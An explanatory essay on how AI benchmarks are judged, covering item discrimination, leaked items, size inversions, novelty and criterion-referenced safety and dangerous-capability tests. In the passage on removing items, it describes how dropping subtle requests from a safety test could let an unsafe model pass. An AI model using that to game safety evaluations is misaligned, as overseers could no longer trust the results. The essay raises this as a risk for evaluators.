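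### A deduction test and its four animals

Item-level data can expose a mismatch within a single benchmark. Task 15 of bAbI, an older collection of simple language tasks, tests basic deduction. A typical item lists which animals each kind of animal fears and includes the fact that Emily is a wolf. The model must then work out what Emily is afraid of. The answer is always a sheep, a mouse, a cat or a wolf.

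*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applied factor analysis to about 1,000 of these items. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying patterns, called factors, that explain why the same models tend to succeed on the same items. An item's loading on a factor shows how strongly the item follows it. The researchers then grouped items with similar loadings on the top three factors.

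| Cluster | Items | Correct answers of those items |
|---|---|---|
| First | 452 | mouse (225), cat (221), wolf (6) |
| Second | 329 | wolf (326), cat (3) |
| Third | 240 | sheep (all) |

All but nine items fall in the main cluster for their answer word. If deduction alone separated the models, the answer word should not matter. The researchers conclude that part of the difference between models comes from a tendency to pick particular animals. For instance, a model might favour "wolf" because people commonly fear wolves.

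A habit of favoring one answer can spread models' scores without any deduction. On these items, a model that always answered "wolf" would score 33%, one that always answered "sheep" 24%, and one that always answered "mouse" 22%, the same as one that always answered "cat". The 11-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores would recur on any new set with the same mix of answers, so a reliability calculation would count it as a real difference between the models.

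These clusters do not show that the models cannot deduce. High scores are easier to interpret than scores near 50%, because a model that gets nearly every item right must be doing more than favouring one animal. Two models near 50% might differ mainly in their guesses.

The same method gave a more favourable result for MMLU-Pro. Its four main factors seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation and recall, more than subjects such as physics or psychology. To check this against other benchmarks, the researchers correlated models' results on each factor's items with their scores on GPQA and Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad problems. Results for the calculation factor correlated with both, and those for recall and conceptual explanation correlated less with either, as expected if the labels were right. A language model proposed the labels and the researchers revised them,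 so they treat the evidence as descriptive.

### When high discrimination is a warning

Geofferey Masters argued in *Item discrimination* (1988) that very high discrimination can be a symptom of a faulty item, although exam designers usually regard high discrimination as good. This happens when an item depends on a second, unwanted trait that strong test takers also tend to have.

*Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993) gives an example from listening tests for Dutch students of German. John de Jong, who constructed the tests, also gave them to native speakers of the same age. Native speakers did unusually well on one item, so its discrimination was high. The item used a conversation about German politics, which German teenagers knew more about than the Dutch students did, however well those students knew German. De Jong deleted it. He also deleted an item from another test with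 unusually low discrimination, because the speaker in the recording contradicted himself.

Suppose performance on an item is the sum of ability, luck and half of a second trait, each with a standard deviation of 1. The second trait's effect on the item's discrimination depends on how strongly it correlates with ability.

| What performance depends on | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Ability and luck only | 0.71 |
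| Also a second trait unrelated to ability | 0.67 |
| Also a second trait with a correlation of 0.8 with ability | 0.80 |

An unrelated trait makes the item look slightly worse, but a related one makes it look better than an item that measures ability alone. The item with the related trait does predict ability well in this group, but it would mislead us about a Dutch student who follows German politics closely, or about a group in which the two traits are not related. Masters warns that selecting the most discriminating items encourages this fault, and that weighting items by discrimination can make it worse. The adaptive test by Hofmann and colleagues both selects and weights items this way, since an item's information grows with the square of its slope.

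Not every highly discriminating item is harmful. *Item discrimination or slope estimation*, another page of the Winsteps manual, states that items which follow ability too predictably do not degrade measurement and only make standard errors look too small and reliability too high. But the same page warns that very high discrimination usually means an item is malfunctioning.

This problem is especially likely with language models because many of their skills improve together. Larger and newer models tend to know more facts, read better and follow formatting instructions more closely. Almost any unintended trait that an item measures is therefore likely to correlate with the intended one and raise the item's discrimination.

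Translated tests offer some evidence that discrimination depends on more than the named skill. If an item separates models because of the mathematics in it, it should do so in any language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* estimated the slopes of MGSM's items separately in each language and found that the rankings of items by slope had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages. The researchers attribute this to surface features of the wording. Imprecise estimates probably also lower the correlation, since slopes are hard to estimate from a limited number of models.

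Items that separate models may not separate people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) used 42 models to calculate item-rest correlations for reading-comprehension questions and compared them with how well the questions discriminate among students. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.23 for questions at the same language level. Models perform differently from one another on these questions mostly for different reasons than students do.

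Masters lists opportunity to learn among the second traits that can inflate discrimination. Leaked test items are a modern case, because some models train on text containing the questions and others do not. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores reflect both generalisation and memorisation of questions, answer options and online discussion of them.

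Suppose ten equally able models would each score 60% on a 500-item benchmark, but five of them have memorised 100 of the items. Those five get all 100 right and 60% of the rest, so they score 68%. KR-21 would be about 0.8, as if most of the variance came from differences in skill. The leaked items would look like the best ones, with an average item-rest correlation of about 0.44, against about zero for the other 400. An evaluator who shortened the benchmark to its most discriminating items would keep the leaked ones. Only fresh items would remove the gap, which is why the paper on memorisation recommends withheld tests that vary the wording of questions.

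### When a smaller model beats a larger one

Another way to look for faulty items is to check them against an order of models that we have reason to trust. Qian and colleagues use size within a family. If a 7-billion-parameter model solves a problem that the 72-billion-parameter model of the same family fails, they count an inversion. Their 11 models come from four families and form ten such pairs, so each item gives ten comparisons. The alignment part of their grade for benchmarks is:

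alignment = e<sup>−12 × inversion rate</sup>

The inversion rate is the share of comparisons that are inversions. The researchers chose the factor of 12 to spread benchmarks' results over the scale. ARC's alignment of 0.87 corresponds to an inversion rate of about 1%. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, has the lowest alignment, 0.23, which corresponds to an inversion rate of about 12%.

Qian and colleagues report that wide spread and high alignment rarely occur together, but their table only partly supports this. Across the 15 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.2. The three benchmarks with the highest Discriminability Scores, all sets of mathematics competition problems, also pass the researchers' threshold of 0.6 for good alignment. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.6, so there may be a trade-off among the other 12.

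Alignment also depends on how difficult a benchmark is, whatever the quality of its items. An inversion happens only when the smaller model gets an item right and the larger one gets it wrong, so inversions must be rare if the smaller model almost always fails or the larger one almost always succeeds. If all items were equally hard and the models' results were independent, the inversion rate would be the smaller model's accuracy times the larger model's error rate.

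| Smaller model's score | Larger model's score | Inversion rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1.8% | 0.81 |
| 45% | 55% | 20% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.8% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.0% | 0.89 |

The items are equally good in every row, but alignment ranges from 0.09 to 0.89. This helps explain why alignment is high on AIME 2024, where models average 19%, and on ARC, where the best model scores 95%. SIQA's scores run from 24% to 53%, the range with the most room for inversions. Luck also adds inversions, though repeated answers, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison, reduce its effect.

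A more basic weakness is the assumption that larger models are more capable, which fails between families. In Navasardyan and Davtyan's ranking, scores rose with size within the Qwen-VL family, but a small model Tencent built for robotics came sixth, ahead of much larger general models. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only models of the same family, and their families' average scores rise with size.

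A larger model isn't necessarily better at everything than a smaller one in the same family. On the newly generated harmful prompts in SSP-Bench, the smallest Gemma-3 model responded safely more often than the 27-billion-parameter one. The alignment measure would count many of those prompts as faulty, although they may have revealed a real weakness. All of WMDP would look faulty, since larger models should score lower on it.

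Statistical models differ in whether they allow for such cases. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the two-parameter model gives the abler language model a better chance on every item, so a weaker one can outdo it on an item only by luck. The paper's alternative places language models and items as points in a shared space, and the distance between them affects the chance of success. One language model can then do better on some groups of questions and worse on others, as real models do.

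These assumptions matter when developers remove items. Qian and colleagues built shorter benchmarks from about 35% of the items, choosing those with few inversions and high discrimination. The average score of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 63.1% to 77.7%, while that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 28.5% to 15.2%, so the gap between them grew from 35 points to 63. Part of this increase comes from removing evidence that smaller models are sometimes better. The shorter benchmarks ranked models much as the full ones did (Kendall's tau of 0.93), but randomly selected items did almost as well (0.91).

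### A wide spread in a familiar order

A benchmark can also measure a real ability and spread models widely, yet add little because earlier tests already rank the models in nearly the same order. Li and colleagues give MMLU as an example. It separated the models of its day well, but its ranking correlated at 0.94 with those of earlier benchmarks such as ARC.

AutoBencher therefore includes a measure of novelty. It fits a regression that predicts each model's accuracy on the new benchmark from its accuracies on earlier ones, then compares the predicted ranking with the real one:

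novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies

The table compares existing benchmarks with AutoBencher's on novelty and on spread, measured by mean absolute deviation. A novelty value near 0 means that earlier results could have predicted the ranking.

| Subject | Novelty, existing | Novelty, AutoBencher | Spread, existing (points) | Spread, AutoBencher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
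| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 | 17.8 | 12.2 |

In mathematics, AutoBencher's benchmark has about a third less spread than the existing tests but far more novelty, meaning its results are harder to predict. Judging by spread alone would favour the existing tests. New rankings can reveal specific gaps in a model's knowledge. For example, Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average across the existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

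Noise can make a benchmark look novel. If graders marked answers by flipping coins, for example, earlier tests could not predict how the models ranked. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by also rewarding separability. They require important topics too, for example by setting a minimum of 500,000 views for a topic's Wikipedia article, because a test of trivia could be novel but useless.

For their short list of spatial benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan multiply spread by new information:

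usefulness = Gini coefficient × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of a benchmark's variance that the benchmarks already on the list can predict. It is zero for the first choice, the pointing test RefSpatial-Bench, whose Gini coefficient is 0.343. After each choice, they recalculate R² for the remaining benchmarks and add the one with the highest product.

Where2Place has the second-highest Gini coefficient, 0.265, but it is another pointing test and ranks models much as RefSpatial-Bench does (correlation 0.86). So it enters only fifth, when its R² is 0.783 and its usefulness is 0.058. MindCube comes second despite a Gini coefficient of only 0.153, because its low R² of 0.087 gives it a usefulness of 0.140. The first four benchmarks account for 78.5% of the total usefulness of all 12.

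Redundant benchmarks also distort averages by counting the same ability twice. The audit found two pairs of nearly interchangeable tests. The first pair tests pointing, and the second tests spatial relations and visual perception. When Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each pair with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the overall ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places.

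They acknowledge that a low R² may reflect noise as well as new information, and they cannot separate the two using published scores. Where2Place has only 100 items and RefSpatial-Bench has 200, so the noise may be considerable.

These methods conflict with Qian and colleagues' grade. Qian and colleagues grade a benchmark higher when it agrees with other benchmarks, because agreement suggests that it measures the right thing, whereas AutoBencher grades it lower because agreement suggests redundancy. MMLU's correlation of 0.94 with earlier tests would raise its grade under Qian and colleagues' system and lower it under AutoBencher.

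If a benchmark's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, that supports its validity, even if it makes the benchmark less necessary. Agreement with tests of quite different abilities suggests that the benchmark measures something general. To separate these cases, Navasardyan and Davtyan remove the part of each spatial benchmark's scores that general capability predicts, then correlate what is left.

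| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The pointing tests still agree closely, so they probably share a specific skill. ERQA, a test of planning and reasoning for robots, agrees with EmbSpatial mostly because better general models do well on both. Across all 66 pairs, the average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so about half the agreement between these spatial benchmarks reflects general capability. None of the 12 benchmarks measures whether a robot completes a physical task, so it is unknown whether the remaining agreement would help anyone choose a model for such tasks.

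## When a benchmark without spread is still useful

A hospital, a regulator or a safety team may only need to know whether a particular model can do a particular thing, and they can learn that from a benchmark even if every model gets the same score. The argument for spread starts from the claim that people run a benchmark to tell models apart, which these users may not need to do.

### Tests with a fixed standard

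Teachers faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. A norm-referenced test compares takers with one another. *Criterion-referenced measurement*, an article from ASCD, a US association for educators, explains why, in 1963, the psychologist Robert Glaser proposed comparing each student with a standard instead. Where teaching works very well, nearly every student scores close to perfect, so comparing their scores means little.

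According to *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, a short review of the research by Dziuban and Vickery (1973), W. James Popham and T. R. Husek held in 1969 that variability is the basic difference between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests, and that it is irrelevant to criterion-referenced ones. For example, if all 30 pupils in a class spell 20 out of 20 words correctly, the teacher cannot rank them but does learn that each of them can spell those words. This test would look bad on the usual statistics, because its variance is zero and the discrimination of every item is undefined. A designer who relied on these figures would discard the questions because all the pupils had learned to answer them.

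Popham and Husek also thought that nobody could tell the two kinds of test apart by looking at them. The same 20 words could be used to rank pupils from several schools. A test is criterion-referenced because of how people use its results, so spread can matter for one use of a benchmark but not another.

They distinguished an ideal criterion-referenced test from a typical one. On the ideal test, everyone with the same score got the same items right, so the score alone shows what a taker can do. The small matrix falls short of this ideal because of models D and E. On a typical test, the items are a sample from a larger group, and the score only estimates how much of that group the taker has mastered.

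Theorists then disagreed about how to measure the quality of such tests. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, attributes the disagreement to the different weight they gave to fixed standards and to precise descriptions of a test's content. Livingston's own proposal, from 1972, was a reliability coefficient that measures distances from the standard instead of from the mean:

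criterion-referenced reliability = (real variance + (mean − standard)²) / (observed variance + (mean − standard)²)

Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 94% on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the standard is 90%. The noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.75 points and their true success rates don't vary, so ordinary reliability is zero. Livingston's coefficient is 16 / (0.56 + 16), or 0.97, because all the models are far above the standard.

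Dziuban and Vickery report Chester Harris's objection that the larger coefficient does not mean a smaller standard error, or necessarily a better judgment of whether a true score is below the standard. In the example, the standard error is 0.75 points whichever coefficient we use. If the standard were 93%, the larger coefficient would fall to 0.64 with no change to the test, because it mostly reflects how far the group is from the standard.

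The chance of a wrong verdict is a more direct measure, and it depends on the number of items. Cranton (1976) gives three right answers out of four as an example of a standard and notes that most of these tests have fewer than ten items. A student with only a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would meet that standard 48% of the time. If the standard were 75 out of 100, the same student would pass less than 1% of the time.

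### Evidence that a test can detect the skill

We can't tell from the pupils' perfect spelling scores whether they learned from the lessons or the words were so easy that any child would know them.

Woodson rejects the claim that criterion-referenced tests need no variance in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, because the claim judges items and tests by the statistics of a sample. Woodson adds in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales* that these statistics depend heavily on the people tested and hold only within a certain range of the trait. By this reasoning, a spelling test need not separate pupils who have all just finished the course, but it should separate people somewhere in its intended range, such as those who have taken the course from those who have not.

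Comparing takers who have a skill with takers who lack it is called a known-group comparison. When the two groups are the same students before and after a course, specialists speak of instructional sensitivity. A simple index for an item is:

sensitivity = share right after teaching − share right before

The table shows three invented items.

| Item | Right before the course | Right after the course | Sensitivity | Discrimination after the course |
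|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 100% | 0.90 | undefined |
| Y | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | undefined |
| Z | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If we analyzed only results from after the course, we would keep only question Z. We could not distinguish question X, which students learned to answer, from question Y, which they could answer all along. To see that difference, we need to include results from people without the skill.

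Dziuban and Vickery describe two studies that used this idea. Richard Cox and Julie Vargas ranked items by a before-and-after index and by an ordinary index of discrimination, and found relatively low correlations between the rankings. The usual analysis would have discarded some items that suited a criterion-referenced test. Stephen Ivens wrote six multiple-choice questions for each of ten objectives in a basic statistics course and gave all 60 to the students before and after teaching. Ivens concluded that picking items by the change in difficulty was a more efficient way to build a criterion-referenced test.

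A before-and-after gain doesn't prove that an item measures the skill, because students may remember the question from the first sitting. A leaked benchmark item can raise a model's score in the same way.

### When every model passes or every model fails

Safety tests often have a fixed standard. Suppose ten models each refuse all of 300 harmful requests. Their scores have no spread, but for each model separately we can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of similar requests. A developer could check whether the test is sensitive by giving the same requests to a version of one model without safety training. If that version complies with 240 of them, the test can detect unsafe behaviour. If it also refuses nearly all, the requests are probably too mild or too obvious to show what the safety training achieved.

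In Ai2's analysis of 16 benchmarks, the 100 models averaged 92% on ToxiGen, a safety benchmark about toxic language. Ai2 calls ToxiGen fairly saturated, and its scores correlated only weakly with the safety trait. The high average is hard to interpret because either most of the models really do behave well on this kind of request, or the test fails to detect models that behave badly. Testing a model known to produce toxic text would help to decide between these explanations.

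A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* quotes a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, about challenges in which a model has to break into a vulnerable program. The system card calls them "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without these skills is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or give experts much help. It describes consistent success as a likely minimum requirement for being useful to attackers. Failure is therefore evidence that a model is not dangerous in this way, but success doesn't settle whether it is.

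| Test | Result for every model | What we learn about each model | What would support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Passes | It behaves safely on requests like these | A model without safety training fails |
| Safety | Fails | It does not meet the standard | Sound answers get full marks |
| Dangerous ability | Fails | It probably lacks a skill needed to cause the harm | Skilled people can solve the tasks |
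| Dangerous ability | Succeeds | The test cannot rule out the harm | A harder test, to learn more |

The third row needs particular care because models can fail for reasons other than lack of skill. The software may be broken, or the evaluators may have given the model too few attempts. The same critique notes that Anthropic had once planned to give a model ten attempts in one of its evaluations, and argues for counting repeated attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

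An example of the last row comes from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Anthropic (2026) released early that year. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the system card, reports that the model scored about 100% on CyBench, the set of computer-security challenges. Anthropic wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in this area.

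Opus 4.6's score of 100% on CyBench shows that it can solve these challenges. But Anthropic can no longer use the benchmark as evidence that the model lacks the skills an attacker needs, because the test is too easy to rule anything out. On a safety test, by contrast, a score of 100% might mean that the model has met a standard.

Another objection in the analysis is that Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so nobody had defined which level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. Without a threshold, even a much harder benchmark would show only that one model is better at hacking than another. According to a later Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations it covers, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Those tests can track progress again, but a gap between two models does not show whether either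 is too dangerous to release.

The CyBench score was a pass@30 score, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds. This narrows the spread. If one model has a 10% chance of success per attempt and another has a 90% chance, they are 80 points apart on a single attempt but only 4 points apart on pass@30, at 96% and 100%. The two models are almost equally useful to an attacker who can retry many times, so pass@30 measures the risk better despite its narrower spread.

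### Removing items that do not separate models

Developers who want more spread, or a shorter test, may delete the items on which models hardly differ. This changes what the score means.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. Twelve models took it. All of them answered 143 questions correctly and all of them missed five, so 148 items (36.5%) separate no pair of models. Pall measures the contribution of each remaining item by the number of pairs it separates. If k of the 12 models get an item right, then:

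pairs separated = k(12 − k)

An item separates the most pairs of models, 36 of 66, when half the models get it right. An item that only one model misses separates 11 pairs. The 134 items that four to nine models got right account for 68.9% of all separations. The number of pairs an item separates equals the variance of its marks multiplied by 144, so an item with a wrong answer key can also separate many pairs.

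Pall concludes that writing questions to cover a domain and writing them to separate systems are different objectives. The 143 easy questions don't help rank the 12 models, but they show that even a model with 4 billion parameters can read many of these regulations correctly. A bank deciding what to automate might find that more useful than a ranking.

The next table shows what would happen to five of the models if we deleted the 148 items, leaving 258.

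| Model | Right answers | Score on 406 items | Score on 258 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 364 | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 347 | 85.5% | 79.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 340 | 83.7% | 76.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 331 | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 305 | 75.1% | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models grows from 14.5 points to 22.9, and the standard deviation rises by 57%. But the best model still has 59 more right answers than the worst, and the models' order stays the same. A paired test that uses only the items on which two models differ would give the same result. Judged by its spread, the benchmark would look much better, but it would be no better at ranking models.

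The shorter benchmark would also be worse for checking whether a model meets a standard. If a bank required a score of 80%, five of the 12 models would pass on the full benchmark, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass on the shorter one. The 80% would then apply only to the questions on which these 12 models disagree, instead of all the questions about Indian regulation that the benchmark's author chose. A different group of models could produce a different set of questions.

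IndiaFinBench also shows why a high score should be compared with the score possible without the skill being tested. In one part, models decide whether two regulations contradict each other. The models average 91.5%, but the right answer is "no" for 53 of the 62 items, so a program that always answered "no" would score 85.5%. Two models scored lower than that. Meeting a standard of 85% here would not show that a model can spot contradictions, however many models met it.

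Removing the easy items in the table lowered the scores, and removing hard items raises them. This probably partly explains why accuracy drifted when Madaan and colleagues removed items with low discrimination. They think the drift may be acceptable if people only want to compare models.

The GSM8K items listed as having the lowest discrimination are not obviously bad. One is about how long a runner called Vanessa took to complete her part of a relay race. Its answer key is correct, but only 10% of the 70 models solved it and its discrimination was −0.26. Another, about a vet's bill, also has a correct key, and 6% of the models solved it. With 70 models, negative values of this size can easily arise by chance among more than a thousand items. Deleting these questions would remove ordinary school mathematics that most of the models could not do.

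Choosing a small set of informative items can also shift scores. Ten 7-billion-parameter models trained by Madaan and colleagues averaged 39.7% on the full ARC Challenge benchmark and 46.2% on the 100 items that tinyBenchmarks selected, even after weighting. A correction based on item response theory lowered the estimate to 42.3%. The scores also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points instead of 0.8.

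Ai2 found that keeping only the most informative 10% of questions in its 16 benchmarks barely changed which models appeared stronger on safety or reasoning. Its estimates of how informative each question is could also help someone delete the most informative ones and produce a weaker safety test that an unsafe model would pass. Ai2 thinks the added transparency is worth this risk, partly because people can already trim tests in similar ways.

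Suppose a safety test has 1,000 requests, and an unsafe model refuses all 900 crude ones but complies with 80 of the 100 subtle ones. It scores 92% and fails a standard of 95%. Without the subtle requests, it scores 100% and passes. Anyone who sets a standard should therefore settle on the items first, or reset the standard whenever the items change.

Zhu and colleagues' Benchmark Health Index grades benchmarks partly by their spread, but they would keep saturated benchmarks, which no longer separate models, only as "basic sanity checks". If a new model scored 60% on GSM8K today, its developer would know that something had gone wrong, perhaps in training or in the software that runs the test.

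### Effects that nearly everyone shows

Psychologists have a similar conflict between two uses of the same test. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word is the name of another colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, note that a large replication project reproduced this effect in 100% of its attempts. Experimenters call such an effect reliable because it keeps appearing. Researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks people consistently, and for that they use the intraclass correlation:

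intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

For a given amount of measurement error, more variance between people makes a measure more reliable. But in the usual test of whether an effect exists, that variance increases the standard error and makes the effect harder to detect.

The table compares two invented tasks, each taken by twenty-five people. Both slow people down by 60 milliseconds on average, with a measurement error of 15 milliseconds, and there is no overall change between sessions.

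| | Task with similar people | Task with varied people |
|---|---|---|
| Real standard deviation between people (ms) | 10 | 40 |
| Observed standard deviation (ms) | 18 | 43 |
| Average effect in standard errors | 16.6 | 7.0 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.31 | 0.88 |

The task on which people differ little gives stronger evidence that the effect exists, but it ranks them poorly. According to *Reliability and statistical power*, many well-known effects are easy to demonstrate even in small samples but have low reliability when researchers measure the same people twice.

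*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability also harms comparisons between groups, although some researchers had thought it didn't matter for such comparisons. Redesigning a task can make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports versions of decision-conflict tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

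The AI counterpart of a Stroop experiment is a test of whether something affects models in general. If a new kind of safety training raises the refusal rate of ten models by about 20 points each, a developer has good evidence that the training works. Because the gains hardly differ, they would be nearly useless for ranking the models.

Many popular tasks rank people badly. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* summarises Hedge and colleagues' explanation that tasks that became popular for their robust effects may have been selected for small differences between people. Choosing AI benchmarks by spread would instead select for large differences between models. A benchmark that exposed a weakness shared by every current model would give them nearly equal scores, so it would get a low grade and might drop out of use.

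### Usefulness depends on the decision

A benchmark is useful for a decision if a plausible result would change that decision. Spread matters only where differences between models would change the decision.

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three models, P, Q and R, to draft the instructions that patients take home. A trial has already shown that all three know enough medicine for the task, so the hospital plans to buy P, the cheapest. Before signing, it considers two benchmarks of 500 items each. One has difficult medical exam questions. The other checks whether a model notices dangerous combinations of drugs, and the hospital requires a score of at least 98% on it.

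| | Medical exam | Drug combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Score of P | 62% | 94.0% |
| Score of Q | 74% | 94.6% |
| Score of R | 88% | 95.0% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Pairs more than 1 point apart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Decision before the test | Buy P | Buy P |
| Decision after the test | Buy P | Buy none of them |

The exam separates every pair of models, but the hospital does not need R's extra knowledge, so it would still buy P. The drug test cannot rank the models, but it shows that all three clearly miss the standard, because a model that really noticed 98% of dangerous combinations would score 95% or lower less than one time in 10,000.

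We can also estimate what each test is worth in dollars. Suppose the hospital had thought there was an 80% chance that P met the standard, and expected to gain $100,000 if it did and lose $300,000 if it did not. Buying P without the drug test would be worth 0.8 × 100,000 − 0.2 × 300,000, or $20,000 on average. Buying P only if it passes the test would avoid nearly all of the losses and raise the expected value to about $80,000. The drug test is therefore worth about $60,000 to this hospital, and the exam is worth nothing.

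The values would be different for a clinic that wanted help with difficult diagnoses and had a pharmacist check every prescription. It would probably choose R because of the exam, and the drug test would not affect its choice.
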